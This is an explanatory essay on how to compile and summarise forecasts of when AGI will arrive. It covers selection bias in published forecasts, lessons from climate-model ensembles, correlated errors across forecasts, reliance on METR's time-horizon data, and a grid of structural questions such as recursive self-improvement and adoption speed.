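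Compilers can also bias a collection by leaving out people who answer "not by then". The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would have passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. MIRI's collection recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil and left Kapor out. The collection also contained several predictions of "70 years" from a group whose members had apparently chosen between AI within 70 years, much later, or never. It recorded the people who chose "within 70 years" and left out the rest. If the organisers had asked about 40 years, the collection would have contained predictions of 40 years. AI Impacts has since corrected at least part of this error.

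Forecasts can also be lost before anyone compiles them. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. A reader of all ten books will find five predictions, all for dates before 2050. Careful reading can recover Kapor's side of the bet, but it can't recover the other five predictions, because nobody wrote them down.

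The remaining mechanism acts even earlier, when people choose their careers. People who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to work in the field, so the experts are partly selected for optimism. This affects surveys of experts as much as it affects their books.

The last filter is the compiler's own rule for which forecasts to include. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, "of varying levels of quality", and mentions 19 surveys, the earliest from 1972. A list of ten or thirteen forecasts leaves out nearly all of them. Compilers' rules don't always favour early dates, and Epoch's, for example, excluded Kokotajlo's early forecast.

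### How large the effect might be

To estimate the size of these biases, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys. Most of the mechanisms behind the biases should be weaker in a survey. People who receive a questionnaire need no special reason to answer, they usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes far less effort than writing a book. An anonymous survey also has no appeal for people who want to be known for a particular view. The median date from surveys was less than a decade later than the median from statements, "at a very rough estimate".

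This comparison can detect only biases that the surveys don't share, and early surveys were an imperfect standard. In a 2016 review, Open Philanthropy found that the participants in most early surveys were mainly people who weren't AI scientists, were mainly researchers and enthusiasts of human-level AI, or were not selected objectively.

People can also decline to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) surveyed several groups of experts, and one conference speaker refused to take part: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely, or thought the idea confused, were staying away. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. Two gave dates earlier than both the mean and the median of the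 original answers, and the third gave a date between the median and the mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but warned that the sample was very small. The other 25 did not answer, and people who reject the question seem unlikely to respond to a second email.

The evidence on experts comes from sorting the people in MIRI's collection into groups. The table combines counts from AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* with medians from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. Each median is the group's middle forecast of the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not.

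| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

AGI researchers' forecasts were 18 years earlier than those of other AI researchers, so the median for the whole collection depends heavily on how many forecasts it includes from each group. AI Impacts treated the gaps between groups as an upper limit on selection bias, which could account for roughly two decades between the two kinds of researcher and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. It concluded that published predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades".

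That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The figure is only an upper limit on the effect of selection, which would be that large only if the AGI researchers know nothing that the others don't. The groups are also tiny, the statements were made over at least twelve years, and the sorting was quick and relied mostly on one person's knowledge of the field.

Expertise could produce the same gap. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people usually do (the planning fallacy). They may be close enough to the work to see before others do that human-level AI is near (expertise). Or the optimists among AI researchers may have moved into AGI (selection). Grace asked whether the shapes of the distributions could distinguish these explanations. The planning fallacy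 might shrink every waiting time by the same fraction, selection would give extra weight to the early part of the AI researchers' distribution, and expertise might rule out certain dates or narrow the range of predictions. These effects would look much alike on a graph, and all three roughly fitted the data.

The choice between these explanations matters, because expertise is a reason to give AGI researchers more weight, while selection and the planning fallacy are reasons to give them less. Later surveys weakly favour expertise. The median date among AI researchers in general moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, as *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* shows. The AGI researchers may have seen something early that their colleagues later recognised, but the colleagues' dates would have moved in the same way if rapid progress had surprised both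 groups.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people have a view on when AGI will arrive, and those with earlier dates are more likely to publish. The published dates would then tend to be earlier than those of the whole group.

| Expected arrival | Forecasters | Share who publish | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 2040s | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| 2050s | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 2060s | 20 | 10% | 2 |
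| Later | 20 | 10% | 2 |

Of all 100 people, 40 expect AGI before 2050 and 60 before 2060, so the median falls in the 2050s. Only 26 of them publish. Ten of the 26 give a date in the 2030s and eight give one in the 2040s, so the published median falls in the 2040s. If the dates are evenly spaced within each decade, the median is 2055 for all 100 views and about 2044 for the published ones.

The published views are also less spread out. The middle half of all the views covers 25 years, from about 2042 to 2067, while the middle half of the published ones covers about 17 years, from 2036 to 2053. Someone who saw only the published views would think the forecasters agree more than they do.

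A compiler who knew the publication rates could correct for unpublished forecasts by dividing each group's count by its rate. Each published forecast for the 2030s would then stand for two people, and each one for the 2060s would stand for ten. The correction is fragile for late dates, because a third published forecast for the 2060s would raise that group's estimate from 20 people to 30. If nobody in a group publishes, its estimate is zero, however many people are in it.

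Nobody knows the publication rates, but a compiler can still work out how strong the filter would have to be to change the result, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. In the example, 18 published dates fall before 2050 and eight fall later, so the true median is after 2050 if people with early dates were more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as likely to publish. In the inventory of late 2026, seven of the ten dated entries fall before 2040 and three after, so the true median is after 2040 if forecasters with early dates were more than about 2.3 times as likely to be listed. A filter that strong is easy to imagine, though the ratio counts each entry equally and ignores the different definitions of AGI.

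### Pressures towards later dates

Other pressures keep early dates out of print, and several came up in an online dispute in 2019. It began with an essay that called the promotion of early AGI dates a "scam" and argued that active pressures to make AGI seem close distorted what people heard. A survey of technology executives was cited as evidence that these pressures had large effects. According to one commenter, 73% of the executives expected a "singularity", a point of runaway technological change, within ten years.

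One critic replied that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at non-profits, so commercial motives explained little. Another participant thought that non-profits and universities also have such motives, because people ask them for advice about a technology that seems both promising and dangerous. The first critic's main objection was that somebody could write an equally persuasive essay arguing for a bias towards late dates. The essay's author said they could not honestly write one, but agreed that people felt pressure to conform to mainstream opinion, which at the time included fairly late dates. The critic suggested that it would be more useful to survey AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

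Another participant described what that discomfort might be. In this person's view, late dates were the dominant opinion among AI researchers, who associated early dates with hype. The participant said many researchers feared that the field would lose credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, especially those who had lived through the "AI winters", when disappointment with AI led to funding cuts. Late dates seemed suitably sceptical and more scientific. The participant linked to public statements by prominent researchers that AGI was far away, so late views were published. But someone compiling forecasts can't get a date from a phrase such as "nowhere close", which appeared in a 2018 headline about two of those researchers.

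Some people keep early forecasts private because their reasons are sensitive. A researcher may expect AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together, and explaining this might prompt somebody to combine them. One participant in the dispute answered that such a person could still publish the dates and say how much of the reasoning they were holding back. That is a good suggestion, but a compiler with a rule like Epoch's would reject the forecast as unexplained. Developers also keep internal results secret for commercial reasons. The missing forecasts are early if those results are better than outsiders think, and late if they are disappointing.

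Quiet revisions can also make the dates in a list too early or too late. By his own account, Kokotajlo's expected dates did not get later from 2020 to 2024, so anyone who cited one of his older forecasts after he had moved to 2027 gave a later date than he then expected. In 2025, a few months after *AI 2027* came out, he wrote in an online discussion that his median was now the end of 2028. A compiler who used only the scenario would have recorded a date that was by then too early.

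### Which pressure is stronger now

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey about when digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own, might exist. The survey came close to the test that the critic had proposed in 2019, because participants also guessed how others in their group would answer. Experts in AI research and policy guessed, on average, that their group's median probability would be 32%, but it was 50%. Social or professional pressure may stop people from voicing early dates, so that each expert thinks the others are more sceptical than they are. Alternatively, the experts may have judged their profession correctly, but the people who took the survey were unusually inclined to expect digital minds soon. The result fits both explanations equally well, but unpublished views would lean early under the first and late under the second.

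There is less doubt about which forecasts attract attention. In the 2025 discussion where Kokotajlo gave his new median, people who disagreed about much else agreed that very early dates were getting most of the coverage. *AI 2027* had its own animated website and a video. A footnote on its front page explained that its makers' medians were somewhat later than 2027, but fewer people see a footnote than a title. One participant had also seen people cite Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", then January 2027, as if it were a date for human-level AI, and attributed the imbalance partly to social media, where surprising predictions get more attention. Another defended the emphasis on early dates because those would require action now, though he also wanted equally vivid scenarios with later dates. A third replied that, even if this emphasis made strategic sense, strategy did not seem to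 be why early forecasts spread more easily than late ones.

The inventory of late 2026 allows a crude repeat of AI Impacts' comparison. Three of its ten dated entries come from people whom organisers asked for a forecast (the expert panel, the superforecasters and the AI researchers), and their median is 2047. The other seven come from people or organisations that chose to forecast, and their median is December 2030. The gap is about sixteen years, compared with less than ten in 2015. Much of it may arise because the three surveys use some of the most demanding definitions of AGI, and one of them dates from 2023. Even so, a summary should report the two groups separately, because a single median for all ten entries hides the largest division in the list.

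Published forecasts can skew toward early dates and still be more accurate than the unpublished ones. Six years after the 2019 dispute, one participant concluded that the "AI boosters" had been broadly right that people were underrating AI. Selective publication is a reason to doubt that a list represents what forecasters believe, but we can't infer from it whether those who stayed silent were better forecasters.

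### Climate models that survive

Climate scientists have argued over a similar filter, which selects models as one generation replaces another. Swanson (2013), in *Emerging selection bias in large-scale climate change simulations*, compared how much warmer 2002–2011 was than 1979–2001 in the CMIP3 models and in those of CMIP5, the generation of about 2012. The spread between simulations was 25% smaller in CMIP5, but the observed warming, which had been well inside the CMIP3 range, was now at the edge of the range, about two standard deviations from the average. In the tropics, the observed warming was 0.16 or 0.23 °C, depending on the dataset, while the average simulated warming was 0.32 °C in CMIP3 and 0.38 °C in CMIP5.

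Swanson then found that the new models resembled the half of the CMIP3 models that had warmed most, and he could not distinguish the two groups' statistics. He suggested that modellers had wanted to reproduce the rapid warming of the Arctic, which CMIP3 had underestimated, so they kept model versions that warmed strongly and changed the others more. He compared this to the decades after Robert Millikan's slightly wrong measurement of the electron's charge, when physicists looked harder for mistakes in values far above Millikan's than in values close to his.

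He called the idea "highly speculative", and one of his own findings does not fit it well. Models that warmed unusually strongly and models that warmed unusually weakly had both disappeared from CMIP5. A preference for warm models would not remove the warmest ones, whereas pressure to stay near the consensus would remove both groups.

The climate scientist Judith Curry welcomed the paper. In *Selection bias in climate model simulations*, she reports that Gavin Schmidt of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies was adamant that modellers, at least at his institute, don't tune their models to observations. Curry thought expectations still influence which version of a model a group chooses for its final runs. A group can select this way without deliberately tuning its model, just as an AI forecast can go unpublished without anybody suppressing it.

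Later work weakened the premise that observed warming had fallen outside the models' range. Skeptical Science's *Claims that climate models overestimate warming are 'unfounded', study shows* describes a study that found no built-in bias in the models over any 15-year period and attributed the mismatches largely to chance. Lin and Huybers (2016), in *Revisiting Whether Recent Surface Temperature Trends Agree with the CMIP5 Ensemble*, used a trend measure that depends less on the starting year and found the observed global trend statistically consistent with CMIP5 for every 15-year period since 1970. They were responding to a different paper. They also still found large regional mismatches, with every simulation warming faster than observed in the eastern equatorial Pacific, and cited evidence that the spread of such ensembles is too small, possibly because modellers anchor on each other's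 results or drop outliers. The claim that selection favoured warm models has therefore lost much of its support, but there is still reason to suspect that selection narrows the spread. The convergence did not last, since the range of climate sensitivity widened again in CMIP6.

Swanson could make his comparison because the CMIP3 archive still existed. Compilers of AI forecasts need a similar archive that includes dates forecasters have since revised or abandoned. Without one, lists will first lose the older forecasts that predicted the earliest dates, because those fail first. A forecast of AGI by 2025 has already failed and will probably be left out of the next list, while a forecast of AGI by 2060 cannot fail for decades.

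## Work out how many separate pieces of evidence the list contains

Even a complete archive could hold less evidence than its length suggests, because several forecasts can be wrong for the same reason. If five forecasters extrapolate the same chart and the chart contains a mistake, correcting it changes all five forecast dates. The chart is a shared input, meaning a dataset, model or assumption that several forecasts rely on.

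### How correlated errors limit an average

Suppose *N* forecasters predict the year of the same event, which happens in year *T*. Forecast *i* is *X*ᵢ = *T* + *e*ᵢ, where the errors *e*ᵢ have mean zero and variance σ². Let ρ (rho) be the average correlation between two forecasters' errors. It is 0 if knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all forecasters always miss by the same amount.

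The error of the average forecast is the sum of the errors divided by *N*. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. Here there are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*].

More forecasts shrink the term (1 − ρ)/*N* but leave ρ untouched. The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent forecasts that would give an equally precise average. Independent forecasts would give a variance of σ²/*N*ₑ, and setting the two expressions equal gives

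*N*ₑ = *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.2, a thousand forecasts are worth slightly less than five independent ones.

An error that all the forecasts share shifts every date by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread of the dates. The variance across the list therefore tends to be only σ²(1 − ρ). If *s* is the standard deviation of the dates on the list, the likely error of their average is about *s*√[ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1/*N*]. The table applies this formula to ten forecasts whose dates have a standard deviation of eight years.

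| Average correlation ρ | Effective number of the ten | Limit for any number of forecasts | Likely error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None | 2.5 years |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 8.4 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 16.2 years |

All four rows describe the same ten dates. Someone who sees only the dates has no way to tell which row applies.

Two of the rows match older ways of reading a spread. The "truth plus error" reading assumes independent errors, so it is the row for ρ = 0. The exchangeable reading treats the truth as itself a random draw. The truth's distance from the centre is then part of every forecaster's error, which makes the correlation between errors exactly one half. Multiplying the spread by a factor κ above 1, to allow for processes that every model leaves out, amounts to assuming a correlation above one half.

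### What averaging did for climate models

Climate scientists can measure how far shared errors limit an average, at least for the present climate. Knutti and colleagues mapped each CMIP3 model's errors by comparing its simulated surface temperatures for 1980–1999 with a reconstruction from observations. If the models had been independent, the correlations between pairs of maps would have centred on zero. Most were positive, and they reached 0.9 for pairs from the same institution or for two resolutions of the same model.

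They then averaged more and more models. The typical local error fell considerably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. Their formula for the curve is the square root of the variance derived above, and it levels off at σ√ρ. The fitted curve levelled off at slightly more than half the error of a single model, so that much error would remain even after averaging infinitely many models of the same quality.

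A limit of one half implies a ρ of about 0.25, since √0.25 = 0.5. The 22 models in the average were therefore worth about three and a half independent ones, and no number of similar models could have been worth more than four. Averaging also reduced the largest errors least, probably because many models misrepresent the same processes. The average of the best few models was more accurate than the average of all of them.

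Knutti and colleagues could estimate the correlation because they had observations for every part of the globe. They could not check the models' projections this way, and they point out that nobody can determine how the dependence carries over to a future that hasn't been observed.

Nobody yet knows the errors in forecasts of when AGI will arrive. When it does arrive, there will be only one error per forecaster, which is too few to estimate how the errors vary together. Forecasters' results on short-range questions could supply many more errors, but forecasters whose errors on next year's benchmark scores are independent may still share a mistaken picture of the next twenty years. A summary therefore has to assume a value for ρ and show how the result changes with other values.

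One reason to start with high values of ρ is that part of every forecaster's error comes from events nobody could have foreseen, such as a war that stops chip production or a discovery that makes training far cheaper. Such an event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, even forecasters who have never read each other's work. If this unforeseeable part and each forecaster's own mistakes both have a standard deviation of eight years, ρ is 0.5, and shared data push it higher.

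### One dataset behind many dates

The most important shared input in recent AI forecasts is METR's time-horizon series. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. For each system, they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^β], where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

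The AI Futures Project, whose staff supply two of the dates in the inventory, used these measurements to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. A company that had one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Their reasons included a switch to METR's newer version of the series and results for newly tested models. They also cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because METR's new trend was faster.

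Other forecasts depend on the series less directly. A February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who also worked on the original paper, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. METR describes it as based on the AI Futures model, which is another group's model and uses METR's data. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, says the newer trend suggests AGI in about three years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives METR's doubling times as one reason for changing the forecast, along with demonstrations the author had seen.

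Published doubling times seem to confirm one another for the same reason. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. In June Anthropic gave roughly four months. The institute's figure comes from METR's data, and Anthropic's may too. If so, these two figures and the two from the AI Futures Project all come from one dataset. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also takes its values directly from METR, so the same trend on Epoch's website is not a second measurement.

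*How to game the METR plot* complains that people concerned with AI safety make "huge updates in timelines" because of this one chart. This reliance matters more because the chart is not very precise. METR itself has documented how much its values depend on a few choices.

### How errors in METR's series would spread

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR calls the shift a natural consequence of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria, so the tasks are also something of a collection of opportunity. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more,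 only five have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

In early March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old method had a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent values by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

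A correction of that kind changes the trend as well as the latest value. If a horizon rises sixteenfold in 16 months, it doubles every four months. Several forecasters who expect an automated coder once the horizon has grown another thousandfold would then all expect to wait about 40 months. If METR lowers the latest value by 20% and leaves the earliest one alone, the doubling time becomes 4.35 months and the wait becomes about 45 months. Everyone who drew a line through those two points has to move their date about five months later.

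Larger revisions are possible. METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026. Without the 34 publicly available tasks, the estimate would be 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the gap reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped to 9 hours despite the better performance, because the extra successes would have allowed a steeper curve, which crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

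Some of these errors would push different forecasts in opposite directions. METR finds that most reasonable alternatives to its method lower the 50% horizons of recent models but often raise their 80% horizons. The same correction could therefore move a forecast based on 50% horizons one way and a forecast based on 80% horizons the other.

The series also has an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All forecasters who need to know whether growth has since sped up or slowed down lost their best evidence at the same time.

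Forecasters can reasonably share an input. If METR's series is the best available measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks, a forecaster who ignores it to stay independent will probably forecast worse. But counting forecasts that share an input as separate confirmations is a mistake.

### Other things forecasters share

Models based on computing power share a different source, Epoch AI. Sarma and colleagues name Epoch among the organisations that track how much computation developers use to train AI systems, and Epoch has also built two forecasting models. Sarma and colleagues rate the trend in computing power as one of the most robust signals, and they cite work by Epoch's staff for it. An error in Epoch's records could therefore affect Epoch's own models, other people's models and Sarma and colleagues' review of them.

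Forecasters also read one another. Below the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter described their medians by how close they were to Lifland's, then revised the description after more thought. This is a common and often sensible way to form an opinion, since Lifland has spent years on the question, but anyone who later counts the commenter's date as a second opinion may be counting part of Lifland's twice.

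A compiler can add a column listing each forecast's main inputs. In the inventory of late 2026, only the two AI Futures entries clearly depend on METR's series. Epoch's Direct Approach and the AI Impacts survey date from 2023, too early to have used it. The expert panel and Metaculus users may have taken the series into account, but their published medians don't show how much.

The column also helps with averaging. Suppose five of ten forecasts rely on one dataset, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, and the other five are independent of them and of each other. A plain average of all ten is as accurate as an average of 3.8 independent forecasts. Discarding four of the five related forecasts raises that number to 6. Averaging the related five first and counting the result as one forecast raises it slightly further, to 6.2.

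### When agreement does count

*Model Independence Day* (Gavin, 2018), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, describes two ways climate models can fail to be independent. Two models may be practically the same model under different names, as happened in CMIP5. Or they may have entirely separate histories and code but rest on the same false assumption about the world. In a list of AI forecasts, a column of inputs will reveal most duplicates, but it can miss an assumption so common that nobody writes it down, such as that investment in AI will keep growing.

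Agreement is good evidence when it would have been unlikely if the conclusion were false. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of predicting AGI before 2040 if that is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. Starting from even odds, one such prediction raises the probability to 67%. The same prediction from a second, equally reliable method raises it to 80% if the two methods make mistakes for unrelated reasons, but leaves it at 67% if the second merely repeats the first, however different they look.

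The philosopher Wendy Parker applied a similar standard to climate models in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). She concluded that, on the arguments she examined, agreement among the models of the time didn't show that a prediction was likely to be true, or even that scientists should be much more confident in it.

Sarma and colleagues are more optimistic about AI forecasts. They note that expert surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. The Metaculus median, for instance, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They conclude that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal", but warn that all the methods have serious limitations. Later in the review, they write that forecasters and AI developers "share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors".

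Both statements can be right, because the methods are independent in some respects and not in others. A survey's median can move because different people answered, a platform's because new users joined, and a model's because its builder chose new growth rates. These three causes are unlikely to have all pushed dates earlier over the same few years by coincidence, so the shift is probably not an accident of one method.

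But all three groups were also watching the same AI systems improve, often on the same tests. If those tests exaggerated the improvement, all three groups would have revised their dates too far. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence that this may well have happened. When researchers hid one of the answer options in a widely used multiple-choice test, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. The shift across methods is good evidence that forecasters had a common reason to revise their dates, but much weaker evidence that the reason was sound. It should not count as three separate confirmations that AGI is near.

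Agreement would be more convincing if it came from measurements that a mistake in the usual tests could not affect. METR looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. This supports the claim of rapid growth outside software, although the data for many of the tests were less robust and the same organisation did the analysis.

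In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the extra productivity that developers get from AI. A badly estimated task length can't change a company's revenue, so these methods could have exposed an error in METR's series. The forecasters' dates moved only slightly earlier, and they reported feeling "somewhat more confident". That small increase in confidence seems about right, because the same three people decided how to turn revenue and productivity into dates and already knew what their earlier model had predicted.

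## Identify the possibilities that no published forecast represents

Forecasts based on revenue, productivity and task length can all give the same date and still share an assumption that none of those measurements can test, for example, that no government or company will slow the work down. Comparing the forecasts won't reveal that assumption. Whoever compiles them has to work out separately what any forecast of AGI must make assumptions about, and then check what the published ones assume.

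A simple way to find these possibilities is to draw a grid with a row for each forecast and a column for each structural question, meaning a question about how AI progress works rather than about the size of some number. Each cell records the forecaster's answer and notes whether the forecaster excluded any answer by assumption or did not address the question. The completed grid shows which answers no forecaster gives and which answers no forecaster combines. The last column should record whether the forecast comes with a quantitative model, because an average of dates leaves out any possibility that somebody has only described in words.

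Three of the questions come from Sarma and colleagues, who trace much of the disagreement about AGI to what they call cruxes: whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up present methods, how quickly AI will keep improving once it matches people, and how quickly the economy will absorb it. Their dates for different combinations of answers run from the late 2020s to the 2050s or later. They don't ask separately about the supply of money, chips and power, and they treat campaigns for a pause as an obstacle to adoption, although a pause would also delay the technology itself. Adding questions about supply, a pause and uneven ability makes six.

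### Six structural questions

The most familiar question is whether present methods can lead to AGI. People who think so point to scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems with more computing power and data, which have held over several orders of magnitude. Yann LeCun disagrees, because large language models lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. His proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting the next piece of text. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger view, in which present systems cannot even invent the architecture that would lead to AGI.

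That version depends on a second question, whether automating AI research speeds it up or runs into bottlenecks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what the answer turns on. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, and let *C* be the ability of the best systems. Better algorithms make systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, often by leaving only the harder ones to find. The strength of each link is its elasticity, ε, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same, progress accelerates by itself when

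ε(discovery, *A*) + ε(discovery, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1,

where "discovery" is the rate at which *A* improves. When the sum is above 1, raising *A* by 1% raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%, so the percentage growth of *A* gets faster as *A* gets larger.

Suppose the first elasticity is 0.4, a 1% gain in ability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in efficiency raises ability by 0.5%. The sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth slows unless somebody adds researchers or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that the 0.8% rises to 1.4%, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

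Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the condition, measuring ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for AI models. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% a point, compared with 4-fold at 15%. They think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

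Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the coauthors, are franker about the limits of this work in a July note for METR (2026). They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also list reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this feedback, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and when it is below 1, the effect of each improvement dies away. In this model, AI development can cross the threshold of 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast below the threshold. Rapid progress in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether AI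 development has crossed it.

A third question is whether the growth in money, chips and power will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that METR's time horizon and the computing power used for AI research both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They assume that algorithms improve only as fast as the supply of computing power for experiments allows, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power's growth rate halved, a horizon that used to double every seven months would double every fourteen.

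To check the theory, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with computing power in a roughly straight line, as the theory requires, though it levelled off slightly at the top. They then applied the theory to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies, and an 80% success rate seven years later than that trend implies. METR has since measured faster growth in the time horizon, so these years are out of date, but the argument for a delay still applies.

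The philosopher Toby Ord also expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. He has published a probability distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. But he justifies its width by the lasting disagreement among experts, not by calculating the effect of slower growth in computing power. His argument for a slowdown and his distribution therefore belong in separate parts of the record.

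A fourth question is whether governments or developers will slow AI down on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could substantially delay deployment even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold. Ord expects the range of politically acceptable AI regulation to look very different by 2035, but neither source quantifies a deliberate slowdown.

Fifth, ability may not arrive at a single threshold. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley, but as they climb, the mist thickens gradually and they cannot name the step at which they entered it. Ability can also rise very unevenly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, because many observers think such agents take only the low-hanging fruit.

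Cunningham and colleagues show how an acceleration in AI progress could end if AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training a system requires two processes that each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power to 55% of what it was, and even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50%. Progress would speed up and then stall until somebody improved the other process. They also distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate inside a few companies while most other work changed slowly.

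The last question is how quickly firms and public bodies will adopt what developers build. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades. The case for slow change, as Sarma and colleagues summarise it, is that factories and robots take time to build, organisations take time to reorganise, and regulators, workers and voters may resist. People who expect fast adoption reply that sufficiently capable AI systems, unlike earlier technologies such as electricity, could solve many of these problems themselves.

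### The grid and its gaps

The table places six views on the grid. The rows for LeCun and for Narayanan and Kapoor follow Sarma and colleagues' account of their views. A dash means the view neither depends on an answer nor clearly gives one.

| View | Present methods suffice? | Automated research speeds up? | Money, chips and power keep growing? | Deliberate slowdown? | Ability arrives evenly? | Fast adoption? | Form |
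|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | As projected | Excluded | Coding first, the rest later | — | Model with dates |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Excluded | More slowly | — | — | — | Model with dates |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | — | Not yet by itself | Perhaps not | Possible | No | Perhaps not | Model without dates |
| Ord, 2026 | — | Possible | More slowly | Possible | No clear threshold | — | Personal distribution |
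| LeCun, 2024 | No | — | — | — | — | — | Rough estimate in words |
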